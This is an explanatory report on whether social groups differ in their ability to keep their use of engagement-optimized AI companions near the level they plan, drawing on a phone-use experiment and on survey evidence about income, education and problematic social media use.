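# Unequal ability to resist engagement-optimized AI companions across social groups

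## What resisting an AI companion means and how unequal ability is measured

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance, emotional support or company. Some companies sell apps for this purpose. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single customizable character. Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, hosts millions of characters that its users have written. Many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), which reanalyzes a survey of 467 US and UK adults who talk to AI for social reasons, reports that about 75% named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion and about 20% named a dedicated companion app.

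This is why the definition depends on how a system is used, not how it is marketed. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Government definitions vary. The State of California's *CA SB243* covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's definition is narrower and, according to Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026), requires the system to remember the user between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), a demand for information, uses a definition broad enough to include almost any chatbot that offers support, advice or entertainment. The choice of definition also affects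 research, because a study that counts only dedicated apps will miss most of the people in the survey above.

### Why companies gain from longer use

Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to increase how often, how long or how intensely people use it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of such training at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The researchers labeled chatbot replies in a large set of past conversations as engaging if, for instance, the user wrote back. They used these labels to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how engaging a reply will be. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. In live tests against the same chatbot without the reward model, conversations were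 up to 70% longer, and retention, the share of users who come back on a later day, rose by more than 30%.

Meta has since done something similar at a larger scale for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained the models mainly on human raters' preferences, and selected training examples partly with a model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of eight new models raised engagement, the best by 19.4% on Meta's measure of depth. The characters also became much better at following their instructions, so some of the extra use may reflect a better product. The tests cannot show whether this is so, because they count a longer conversation as a gain whether or not the user wanted it.

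Longer use doesn't always bring in more income. Character.AI's paid tier costs a flat $9.99 a month, so an extra hour from a subscriber raises income only if it makes that person more likely to renew, while the company pays for the computing behind every reply. Most users never subscribe, though. Rijo cites an estimate from the ad quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% do, which pushes companies toward advertising, where income is more closely tied to use. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular companion apps and found that one of them, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. All five also used in-app currencies, virtual money that users can spend on things like gifts for a character or extra images. Conversations are also valuable as training data, as Meta's project shows.

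Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these matters. The FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from their companions and to report any link they have drawn between income and measures of use.

### Use, control and harm

In this report, resisting an AI companion means keeping use near the level one would choose in advance, so heavy use is not in itself a failure to resist. A widower who plans to spend an hour each evening with a companion, and does, has resisted it as well as someone who planned not to use one and didn't.

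Long conversations with an AI companion may even help the user. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviewing the research for the *International AI Safety Report*, found some studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness. In others, heavy use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, and at least one found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) lists practicing difficult social situations among the possible benefits for teenagers. A definition that treated every long conversation as a loss of control would ignore these possible benefits.

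The level chosen in advance matters because people can want something and also want not to want it. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who craves one now but is trying to quit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how this conflict affects engagement figures. Their model user has an impulsive side that reacts to whatever comes next and a forward-looking side that weighs up the whole session. If only the forward-looking side made decisions, longer sessions would mean happier users. Once impulse makes some of the decisions, a longer session can mean that the user is getting either more or less out of the product. Even though the platform in the model is designed only to make users happy, it can still go wrong by treating behavior as preference. The result is theoretical, but it shows that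 minutes of use alone cannot establish whether users are benefiting.

A weakness of this definition is that what people want depends on what else they have. Someone with no friends nearby may sincerely choose to spend three hours a day with an AI companion, and the definition would not count this as a failure to resist. One might still think that person is badly served, but the problem would be loneliness rather than a lack of self-control.

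Researchers comparing social groups can easily confuse three gaps. The gap in use is the difference in how much groups use a product. The gap in control is the difference in how far their actual use exceeds the use they say or show they want. The gap in harm is the difference in how strongly the same use, or the same overuse, is associated with worse outcomes. An invented example with two groups shows how one gap can occur without another.

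| Average per person, per day | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes used | 90 | 60 |
| Minutes wanted | 80 | 30 |
| Minutes of overuse | 10 | 30 |
| Minutes of sleep lost for every 10 minutes of overuse | 8 | 2 |
| Total minutes of sleep lost | 8 | 6 |

Group A uses the companion more, but Group B has more trouble controlling its use, with three times as much overuse. Group A still loses more sleep per minute of overuse, perhaps because its members have to get up earlier, and it loses slightly more sleep overall.

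A survey of use would record only the first row. Its readers would conclude that Group A had the problem and might propose a limit of 60 minutes a day. If every member matched their group's average, that limit would take away 20 minutes that each person in Group A wanted. It would not help Group B, whose members already stop at 60 minutes and wish they had stopped at 30.

Even the third row does not measure willpower. Group B might have a version of the product that is more strongly optimized for engagement, or fewer other things to do in the evening. Ability here depends on people's circumstances as well as on the people themselves, so a gap in control shows that one group is managing less well but not why.

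A group's average use can be moderate even when many of its members are struggling. In the survey that *Self-Expansion Through AI* reanalyzes, people spent an average of about 5.5 hours a week with their companions, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 7.5 hours. Since nobody can spend less than zero hours, a spread that wide means a minority of very heavy users pulls the average up.

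### How researchers measure the gaps

The simplest method is to ask people how long they spend with a companion, but people are bad at estimating their screen time. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates fell within 5% of the time their devices had logged.

Errors in self-reported use can distort comparisons between groups because some groups appear to misjudge their use more than others. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* compared students' estimates of their time on four social media platforms with logged time. Men reported about 110 minutes a day and logged 88, while women reported about 169 and logged 111. The gap between men and women was 59 minutes in the estimates but 23 in the logs, so more than half of the reported gap came from errors in the estimates.

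Errors of this kind could also distort comparisons by education or social support. In a sample of 495 adolescents, *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* found that mismatches between reported and logged time were associated with lower scores on a vocabulary test. Children's vocabulary scores tend to rise with their parents' education, so what looks like a steady change in use as income or education rises may partly be a change in how accurately people report their use. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which less accurate reporters were also lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life. This is a problem for studies of AI companions because lonely people are among the users researchers most want to know about.

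Logged time, which a phone or a company records automatically, doesn't rely on people's memory. Studies that use people's own estimates have often linked heavy screen time to lower well-being, but with logged time the link is usually weak or absent, according to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*. Unhappy people may overestimate their use, or total minutes may be too crude a measure to detect the harm.

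A more basic problem with using phone logs to study companions is that they don't show what people use an app for. A log can show that someone spent 40 minutes in ChatGPT, but not whether they were working on a tax form or talking about a breakup. The company could tell from the conversations, but Bengio and colleagues note that outside researchers have little access to such data. The FTC order requires detailed figures, including daily minutes for the typical user and for the heaviest 5% of users, but it requires them only by age group. Even complete answers would therefore not show how use differs by income, education or race. Usage logs of any kind also don't record how long the person wanted to spend.

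Problematic-use scales come closer to measuring loss of control. These questionnaires ask about lost control, conflict, neglect and distress, and a high score counts as problematic use, which is not a clinical diagnosis. Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) draws on users' stories to describe, among other types, people whose absorption in role-play interferes with their responsibilities and people who put a chatbot ahead of their human relationships. A total score, however, mixes control with harm. Two people may each run half an hour over the time they planned, but the one with a strict boss or a crowded home will report more conflict. If poorer people score higher on such a scale, the reason could be weaker control, more serious consequences or both.

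A more direct approach is to ask people how much they would like to cut back. The invented example uses this figure, which is probably the closest thing to a simple measure of the gap in control. But the answers reflect guilt as well as preference. Parents who have read widely about the dangers of screens may want to cut back a lot even if they keep to their plans better than most. Answers may also differ between a Sunday evening, after a wasted weekend, and a Tuesday.

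Economists sometimes measure how much people want a limit on their own behavior by what they will give up to get it, rather than by asking them. A researcher might offer a choice between $10 and an app that blocks the companion after 30 minutes. Someone who takes the blocker wants the limit enough to give up $10 for it. But people may take the money because they have good control, because they wrongly expect to have no trouble stopping, or because their budget is tight. The method is therefore weakest for comparing income groups, since a poorer person may want the limit just as badly as a richer one but need the $10 more.

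None of these measures is good enough alone. The most convincing study would ask people beforehand what they want, log what they do, and separately track their sleep, money or relationships, with enough people in each social group to compare the groups.

### Helping people keep to their limits

The same distinctions apply to measures meant to help people resist. A high-agency measure, such as an optional timer, works only if the person notices it, understands it and keeps acting on it. A low-agency measure, such as a price rise or a ban on a design feature, requires no effort from the person. If the ability to resist is unequal, a timer could give the most help to the people who need it least, but this would have to be tested.

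The question is whether people's success in keeping to a chosen level of use varies with income, education, age, race or social support, and which tools and rules have narrowed the differences. Most of the evidence on social differences comes from phones, games and social media, with some from tobacco and gambling. AI companions use many of the same techniques, but users can also become attached to a companion as if someone were there, which could make the differences between groups larger, smaller or different in kind. Applying findings from these other products to companions is an inference unless someone has measured the effect in companions directly.

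## How temptation and habit produce more use than people want

Economists who study addictive goods look for two forces, temptation and habit formation. Temptation is the extra pull of using something now, which the person would not endorse when planning ahead. Habit formation means that use today raises use later. Habit alone needn't be a problem, since people form plenty of habits they are glad to have. It is more serious when combined with temptation, because an hour that someone didn't want to spend this week also raises next week's use. Many people are also naive, in the sense that they underestimate their future temptation and so their future use.

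In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how temptation and habit affect phone use, through a 2020 randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The experiment did not cover AI companions. It comes close to a study that could measure a gap in control, but it is weaker as a comparison of social groups.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram that gave no hint of the topic. About 26,000 people clicked, and 1,933 stayed to the end and entered the main analysis. All were US residents aged 18 to 64 who used a single Android phone. They installed Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants started out spending an average of 333 minutes a day on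 their phones, 153 of them on these six. (The researchers often call this "social media use," which is a little loose given that it includes browsers.)

After three weeks of logging, the researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people got both and some got neither. A quarter of participants were offered a bonus for using the six apps less. It paid $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, which works out to $2.50 per hour of reduction. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it began, which let the researchers see whether they would prepare for it.

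The other treatment let 60% of participants use Phone Dashboard to set their own daily time limit on any app, but didn't pay them to do so. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some participants could extend it immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all (the researchers are studying these delays separately).

### What the payments and limits did

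The bonus cut use of the six apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. People gave up nearly an hour a day for $2.50, so a good part of their use can't have been worth much to them. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This lasting effect is the main evidence of habit formation.

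Participants predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, which was almost exactly right, and that some of the reduction would last. Someone who took habit into account would cut back before the payments started, to make them easier to earn. But in the three weeks beforehand, the bonus group used the apps only 5 minutes a day less, and most of that reduction came early on, whereas planning would predict more of it later. People seem to know that habits form but ignore this when deciding how much to use their phones.

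The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and by 19 minutes a day in the final week. About 89% of people with access at some point set a limit strict enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. If everyone had kept to their limits, use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day, but many people extended them.

These figures probably overstate how well limits work in ordinary life. The researchers used surveys to ask participants how much they would ideally use each app, then encouraged them to set limits to match. They expect that merely offering the function would have had less effect. They also excluded the roughly 5% of people who already used an app to restrict their phone use.

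The limits led participants to spend 12 more minutes a day on other apps, about half the time the limits saved, and, by their own estimates, another 4 minutes on other devices. The bonus produced no detectable shift to other apps, and people who received it reported using the six apps less on their other devices too. The researchers do not explain this difference.

To measure naivete, the researchers asked people to predict their use over the coming weeks and offered a small reward for accuracy. The comparison group, which had neither the bonus nor the limits, underestimated its use by an average of 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. This error was small, but it recurred in every survey, even though the researchers had just told people how much they had been using the apps.

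People were also willing to give up $4.20, on average, to keep the limit function for three weeks. About 58% would give up something, and 20% more than $10. From participants' own predictions, the researchers also calculated that someone with no wish to change their behavior should have valued the bonus at about $39. The average participant valued it at $64, which suggests that they wanted the incentive to change as well as the money.

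The effects on well-being were modest. Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended. The bonus raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations and the limits by 0.04. The effect of the limits could easily be chance, and the effect of the bonus is less certain after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Any gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A few weeks may be too short to show such changes, or the unwanted time may do most people little harm.

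### The model, step by step

The 22-minute reduction came from one tool over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much people would cut their use in the long run if they felt no temptation, using a model of how a person decides how long to stay on an app.

In the model, people keep going until another hour is worth nothing more to them than whatever else they could be doing. Four things determine that point: the appeal of the app, the habit built up from past use, any price, and temptation. Each additional hour in a day is also worth less than the one before. Put together, these give daily use, x*:

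x* = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η)

| Symbol | Meaning | What it comes from | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x* | Hours a day on the six apps | Phone logs | 2.55 at the start |
| p | Price of an hour | Zero normally, $2.50 under the bonus | – |
| −η | How much less the next hour is worth for each extra hour of daily use (η itself is negative) | Response to the bonus | $2.68 |
| γ | Temptation, in dollars per hour | Effect of the limits | $1.09 |
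| s | Habit stock, or what remains of past use | Past use and ρ | – |
| ρ | Share of the habit stock and latest use that carries over to the next three weeks | How fast the bonus effect faded | 0.299 |
| ζ | How much each unit of habit stock adds to the value of an hour | Size of the lasting bonus effect | $3.08 |
| ξ | The app's appeal apart from habit and temptation | Each person's use at the start | Varies |

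A high ξ is not a self-control problem. Only γ makes people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes, or 0.932 hours, so the slope −η is 2.50 / 0.932 = 2.68. The researchers assume that the limits removed temptation completely. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, which gives a temptation of 2.68 × 0.405 = $1.09 an hour. (Rounding the effect to 24 minutes gives $1.07.) A charge of about $1.09 an hour would therefore reduce use to the level people would choose in advance, before any change in habit. At the same slope, the 6.13-minute prediction error corresponds to 27 cents an hour, so people underestimate their temptation by about a quarter.

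Estimating habit takes two steps. The bonus reduced use by 55.9 minutes, then by 19.2 and 12.3 in the following three-week periods. If habit lasted only one period, each effect would be the same fraction of the one before. The second fraction (12.3 / 19.2 = 0.64) is larger than the first (19.2 / 55.9 = 0.34) because some of the original reduction still affects use. The difference between the fractions is ρ, the persistence of habit, which is about 0.30. The second step is to calculate λ, the extra use that each unit of habit stock produces, which equals ζ / (−η), or 19.2 / (0.299 × 55.9) = 1.15. These values match the published estimates to within rounding.

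Now suppose use settles at a steady level. The habit stock then settles at ρ / (1 − ρ), or 0.43, of daily use, and each unit of stock produces 1.15 units of new use. So every minute of steady use supports another 0.49 minutes through habit, those 0.49 minutes support another 0.24, and so on. The whole series adds up to

1 / (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) = 1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96

The paper's main result is about 48 minutes a day (24.3 minutes multiplied by 1.96), or 31% of the 153 minutes people spent on the six apps.

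About half of that 48 minutes comes from the direct effect of the limits and the other half from the model. There is some reason to doubt the second half. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded. The same estimates predict a reduction of about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks of the experiment, but the actual effect had slipped to around 20. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to prices. The 48 minutes could still be right if motivation faded, but it might be too high if habit responds differently to limits.

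The estimate may also be too low. People with limits could extend them, and they still said they wanted to cut their phone use by 9.5%, compared with 15% among people without limits. If the limits removed only part of the temptation, true temptation must be larger than estimated. In the online appendix, Allcott and colleagues use these answers to estimate that the limits removed a little under 40% of it, which would raise overuse to 123 minutes a day. That is hard to believe, because it would make four-fifths of all use of these apps unwanted in a sample where 42% of people said they used their phones the right amount. Most of the other methods give between 43 and 91 minutes, and the statistical uncertainty around the main estimate alone runs from 34 to 75.

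For comparison, participants said they wanted to cut their total phone use by an average of 19%. On a cautious reading, at least 16% of use on the six apps was more than people wanted, and the long-run figure may be about twice that.

The dollar loss is easier to cross-check. The loss from overuse rises from almost nothing in the first minutes to about $1.09 an hour in the last ones, so the average is half that. Over 24.3 minutes a day, this comes to $4.62 in three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) scale this up to about $20.3 billion a year for the United States. They add that people can overuse a product and still benefit greatly from it.

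### How the same temptation can cause more overuse

In the model, overuse before counting the effect of habit is temptation divided by the slope, γ / (−η). Two people with the same temptation can therefore overuse an app by different amounts if their slopes differ. The example below compares the average participant with a hypothetical person whose demand is half as steep.

| Illustration | Average participant | Invented person |
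|---|---|---|
| Temptation, per hour | $1.09 | $1.09 |
| Loss in value of the next hour for each extra daily hour | $2.68 | $1.34 |
| Overuse before habit, minutes a day | 24.3 | 48.6 |
| Overuse after habit builds up, minutes a day | 47.5 | 95.0 |

Someone's demand might be less steep because what they give up rises slowly as they stay on longer. Two people with equal willpower can face the same small temptation to stay on their phones and overshoot the point where they meant to stop by different amounts. For a parent with an early shift, the first half hour displaces little, but the next delays the children's bedtime and the one after that cuts into sleep, so the temptation adds little extra use. Someone with an empty evening and nobody to see gives up very little in the first hour and not much more in the third, so the same temptation adds much more.

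The last row of the table also assumes that λ is the same for both people. If ζ were the same instead, halving the slope would double λ, and the multiplier would jump from 2 to about 50, which is absurd. The model is a fair approximation near the average participant but shouldn't be used for people far from the average.

People with fewer alternatives do not necessarily overuse apps more. If an app is someone's only way to reach their friends, a payment of $2.50 an hour may hardly change how much they use it. Their demand curve is then steeper than average, so the same temptation produces less overuse, even though their total use may be high. The experiment did not address whether this case or the opposite one is more common among poor or isolated people.

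### Differences between people

The effect varies widely between people. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues report that temptation and habit add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants (26% in the original paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

These individual figures depend on how strict a limit each person chose. Someone who overuses an app without realizing it, and so sets no limit, counts as having almost no overuse. The method could understate overuse among the most naive people. If naivete varied with education or age, it would also distort comparisons between those groups.

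Before seeing any results, the researchers chose six characteristics by which to divide the sample. The bonus and the limits improved a combined survey score for addiction and well-being by similar amounts for people with and without a college degree, people under and over 30, and people who were lighter and heavier users at the start of the study. The bonus also helped men and women by similar amounts, but the limits seemed to help women more. The last two characteristics were how much people wanted to restrict their use and how addicted they felt. Both treatments helped people in the upper half of either measure two to three times as much as people in the lower half.

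The result for education is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people without a degree can benefit from a limit about as much as graduates do. But every participant with access to the limits got the same guided help in setting them. The benefits might have been less equal if participants had been left to find the function in a settings menu. The comparison also covers only how much the tool helped each group, not how much each group overused its phone to begin with.

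The researchers recorded income and race but did not include either among the six characteristics they used to compare people. They also did not divide people by loneliness or social support, which would matter most for AI companions.

The sample also represents US adults poorly. Two-thirds of participants had a college degree, against 30% nationally, and their average age was 34, against 48. When Allcott and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, their estimate of overuse rose from 47.5 to 52.2 minutes a day. The increase came from a stronger estimate of habit, while estimated temptation fell slightly, to $1.00 an hour, so it doesn't support the idea that less educated or older people have more trouble with self-control. The margin of error, from 32 to 112 minutes, also easily includes the original figure. Graduates were still overrepresented after the reweighting, at 55%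 of the sample.

In a future study that did compare income groups, a bonus of $2.50 an hour would mean more to poorer participants, who might cut back further to earn it. Their demand would then look less steep, and the model would estimate a lower temptation in dollars for them even if limits cut their use by as many minutes as anyone else's. Minutes are a safer basis for comparing rich and poor because the slope cancels out of the estimate of overuse in minutes.

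### How far the results reach

The experiment began in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. Allcott and colleagues doubt that this changed the results much, since people answered questions about self-control similarly in 2019 and 2020, and the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic went on. A bigger concern may be that short videos have spread across most of the apps since 2020. *Just One More Clip* argues that these videos worsen self-control problems, because each decision to keep watching covers less time than the temptation lasts.

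The model also treats each person separately, but one person's posts and messages draw in others, so overuse can spread through a group of friends. The researchers say this would make the total effect of overuse larger than they estimate. A conversation with an AI companion doesn't depend on friends being online, so this reason for overuse may be weaker with AI companions.

All the participants were adults. The main effects were similar among those under 30, whose average age was 24, but minors could differ. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that children and teenagers may form habits more easily and know less about their own self-control problems. They also point out that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them. If so, it is harder to define a 14-year-old's overuse as the gap between actual and planned use.

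## Which social groups overuse digital media and which are harmed

Allcott and colleagues logged phone use in detail but did not compare income groups. The studies that do compare them rely on questionnaires, mostly of schoolchildren, and their results differ for time spent, loss of control and harm. In the United States, young children in poorer homes spend about twice as long on screens as those in richer homes. Loss of control is only weakly related to family wealth, and it is not always more common in poorer families. At the same level of problematic use, poorer adolescents have slightly lower well-being than richer ones.

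### Time on screens

The clearest income differences are among young children. In Common Sense Media's *The 2025 Common Sense Census* (2025), US parents reported that their children aged 8 and under used screens for an average of about two and a half hours a day. Children in lower-income households averaged 3 hours 48 minutes and those in higher-income households 1 hour 52 minutes, according to *New data*, a summary of the results by the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi. Boys spent about half an hour more than girls, so the income gap was nearly four times the gender gap.

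Common Sense Media (2020) had already found that children in lower-income households used screens for nearly two hours a day more than children in higher-income households, and that Black and Hispanic children used them more than White children. Black and Hispanic families in the US have lower incomes on average, so a simple comparison by race partly reflects differences in income.

Poorer children also get their own phones earlier. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 3,054 US parents of children aged 12 and under. Among lower-income parents, 31% said their child had a smartphone, compared with 20% of middle-income and 16% of upper-income parents, according to The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots*, which reprints the results. In the same survey, 44% of Black parents thought it acceptable for a child to own a smartphone before age 12, compared with 28% of Hispanic,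 22% of White and 17% of Asian parents.

None of this measures control over media use. Parents decide most of a three-year-old's screen time, and in the Common Sense survey 66% said they sometimes or often used screens to keep a child busy while they got things done. A parent who works long hours and has no other childcare may give a child a tablet for exactly as long as planned. Overall, 35% of parents thought their child spent too much time with media, and 59% thought the amount was about right.

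There is less evidence on adults, and some of it suggests the opposite pattern. Gui and Büchi (2019), in *From Use to Overuse*, found that better-educated Italians used more kinds of online communication than less-educated ones, but they counted kinds of use, not hours. The OECD's *Screen time and subjective well-being* (2025), which draws on a poll of 14,611 people in 14 countries, does not break down screen time by income or race. The twofold difference among American children may therefore not hold for adults.

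### Loss of control

Most of the evidence on how well adolescents control their social media use comes from one survey, Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, which an international network of researchers runs every four years with the World Health Organization. It covers 11-, 13- and 15-year-olds, mainly in Europe. Students answer nine yes-or-no questions about social media, including whether they have tried and failed to cut down, neglected hobbies, lied about their use or gone online to escape bad feelings.

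Lenzi, Elgar and colleagues (2022), in *Can an equal world reduce problematic social media use?*, analyzed 2017/18 survey answers from 179,049 adolescents in 43 countries and regions. They classified adolescents as problematic users if they answered yes to six or more questions about their social media use, as 7.2% did.

The survey measures family wealth by asking about cars, computers, bathrooms, dishwashers, holidays abroad and whether the child has a bedroom. Lenzi and colleagues turned the answers into two scores from 0 to 1. The less a student's family has, the higher the student's absolute deprivation. Relative deprivation is the average gap in wealth between the student's family and the families of better-off schoolmates, divided by the school's average family wealth. A student from a comfortable family can still be relatively deprived at a very rich school.

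Taken separately, neither score was related to problematic use. The odds ratio, which equals 1 when there is no difference, was 0.97 for absolute deprivation and 0.94 for relative deprivation. In a model that included both scores, along with age, gender, social support and features of the school and country, the ratio rose to 2.52 for relative deprivation and fell to 0.50 for absolute deprivation. At the same level of absolute deprivation, students who were poorer compared with their schoolmates had more problematic use, but among students in the same relative position, those from poorer families had less.

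These ratios look dramatic because they compare the two extremes of each scale. An increase of one standard deviation, a more ordinary difference, corresponds to about 15% higher odds of problematic use for relative deprivation and about 18% lower odds for absolute deprivation. Starting from 7.2%, a 15% increase in the odds brings problematic use to about 8.2%. Poorer students usually score higher on both scales, so the two effects largely cancel out.

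The results may mean that problematic use is slightly more common among the richest and poorest students in a school than among those in the middle. Relative deprivation hardly changes near the top, where few schoolmates are better off, and rises quickly near the bottom. A model that includes both scores could therefore produce these opposite signs even if students never compared themselves with anyone.

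The result for relative deprivation may also depend on how researchers analyze the data. *The association of relative deprivation, interpersonal relationships, and problematic social media use* (Lu, Liu and Lin, 2025) used the same survey round, with 190,707 adolescents, and found no overall association between relative deprivation and problematic use, but did find small indirect ones. More relatively deprived students got on worse with teachers, classmates and family and were bullied more, and students with these problems reported more symptoms of problematic use. The indirect effects totaled 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of a quarter of one symptom between the least and the most deprived students.

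Lu and colleagues averaged the nine answers instead of setting a cutoff at six, and they estimated missing answers, whereas Lenzi and colleagues dropped students with missing answers. Either choice could explain the disagreement. If such choices can make the finding disappear, it is weak evidence that poorer teenagers have less control.

The evidence on unequal schools is more consistent. Both teams found that problematic use was more common in them, but the effect is small. In Lenzi and colleagues' main model, students' odds of problematic use were about 6% higher in a school one standard deviation more unequal than another.

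Students with more support from family and friends were less likely to report problematic use, but it is unclear which kind of support matters more. Before adjustment, each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 19% lower odds of reporting problematic use for family support and 7% lower odds for support from friends. After adjustment, the odds were 1% lower for family support and 15% lower for support from friends.

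Lenzi and colleagues also tested whether inequality is more strongly linked to problematic use among students who lack support. The link with relative deprivation was slightly stronger among students with less support from friends, and the link with national income inequality was slightly stronger among those with less support from family. (The abstract says the result for friends concerns school inequality, but the results table shows it for relative deprivation.) Both effects were very small, and including them didn't improve the model's fit. So students with little support report more problematic use, but there is not much evidence that lack of support makes the effect of inequality worse.

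Age and gender matter at least as much as wealth. After adjustment, girls had 28% higher odds of problematic use than boys, and 13- and 15-year-olds had about 30% higher odds than 11-year-olds.

For adults, the best evidence is Gui and Büchi's survey of 2,008 Italian internet users in May 2017. Respondents rated how far they agreed that they spent more time online than they would like, often tried to do too many things at once online, and lost time for more important things. Between 26% and 43% agreed with each statement. The first statement comes close to measuring the gap between actual and wanted use, while the second is more about feeling overloaded.

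University graduates and people with less education gave similar answers about overuse. Gui and Büchi then used a path model to separate the direct link between education and overuse from links through other factors that vary with education. Graduates used more kinds of online communication and felt more pressure from other people to reply quickly, know how to use various apps and be active on social networks. Both the wider use and the pressure were associated with more perceived overuse. But when the model held use and pressure constant, graduates reported less overuse than people with less education.

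| Path from a university degree to perceived overuse | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.33 |
| Through more social pressure | +0.08 |
| Through more kinds of online communication | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.20 |

The comparison group is people who did not finish high school, and the figures are roughly in points on the five-point agreement scale. Each indirect effect is the product of two links. For example, the 0.08 is the extra pressure graduates feel multiplied by the extra overuse associated with each unit of pressure. The indirect effects cancel about two-fifths of the direct effect, leaving a small total effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

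Gui and Büchi say these opposing paths explain why the raw answers were so similar, but the paths can't fully explain this because they still leave a difference of −0.20. Age probably accounts for much of the rest, because the model adjusts for it and younger Italians are more likely both to have degrees and to report overuse.

Less-educated Italians felt they overused the internet about as much as graduates did, although they used fewer kinds of communication and felt less pressure to be online. Gui and Büchi suggest that education helps people cope with a large flow of information. Another possible explanation is that graduates want to spend more time online, perhaps because of their jobs, so the same number of hours exceeds their target by less. The survey did not ask how much time people wanted to spend online.

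As with the adolescents, women reported slightly more overuse than men. Older people reported less than younger ones. Neither Gui and Büchi nor Lenzi and colleagues compared people by race.

### Harm from the same level of problematic use

The largest study of the gap in harm is *Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing* (Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*. It combined the 2018 and 2022 rounds of the school survey, covering 331,240 adolescents in 43 countries. It counted each student's symptoms of problematic use, from 0 to 9, and compared students within the same school, adjusting for age, gender and how often they used social media.

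The two outcomes were students' ratings of their lives, from 0 to 10, and how often they had psychological complaints (feeling low, irritable or nervous, or sleeping badly), scored from 0 to 4. The researchers divided the students in each country into three groups by family wealth. The last column of the table multiplies the life-rating figure by six, the number of symptoms that Lenzi and colleagues counted as problematic use.

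| Family wealth | Complaints, per symptom | Life rating, per symptom | Life rating, at six symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | +0.161 | −0.198 | −1.19 |
| Middle group | +0.158 | −0.184 | −1.10 |
| Highest group | +0.153 | −0.173 | −1.04 |

Gracia and colleagues describe the association as roughly 5–10% weaker among richer adolescents, but by their coefficients it is 5% weaker for complaints and about 13% weaker for life ratings. A student with six symptoms rates life more than a full point lower than a student with none, whatever the family's wealth. For the poorest group, the gap is 0.15 points larger, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

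The companion article by Celik and Gracia (2026), in *Problematic social media use and adolescent mental well-being*, has very similar results. Among 144,934 adolescents in 35 countries, the association between problematic use and complaints was about 4% weaker in the richest third than in the poorest, and the association with life satisfaction was 12% weaker. The data come from the 2017/18 round that the chapter also uses, so the article isn't independent confirmation. But it helps show how small the gradient is for most students. The average student had 1.87 symptoms, and at that level the difference in the association between rich and poor amounts to about 0.04 points on the life satisfaction scale. At an average level of problematic use, the richest third were already 0.29 points more satisfied than the poorest third.

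Gracia and colleagues found a clear gradient for complaints only in the group they call Anglo-Celtic (Canada, England, Ireland, Scotland and Wales). In the Mediterranean countries and around the Caucasus and Black Sea, the association with complaints was strongest in the middle wealth group.

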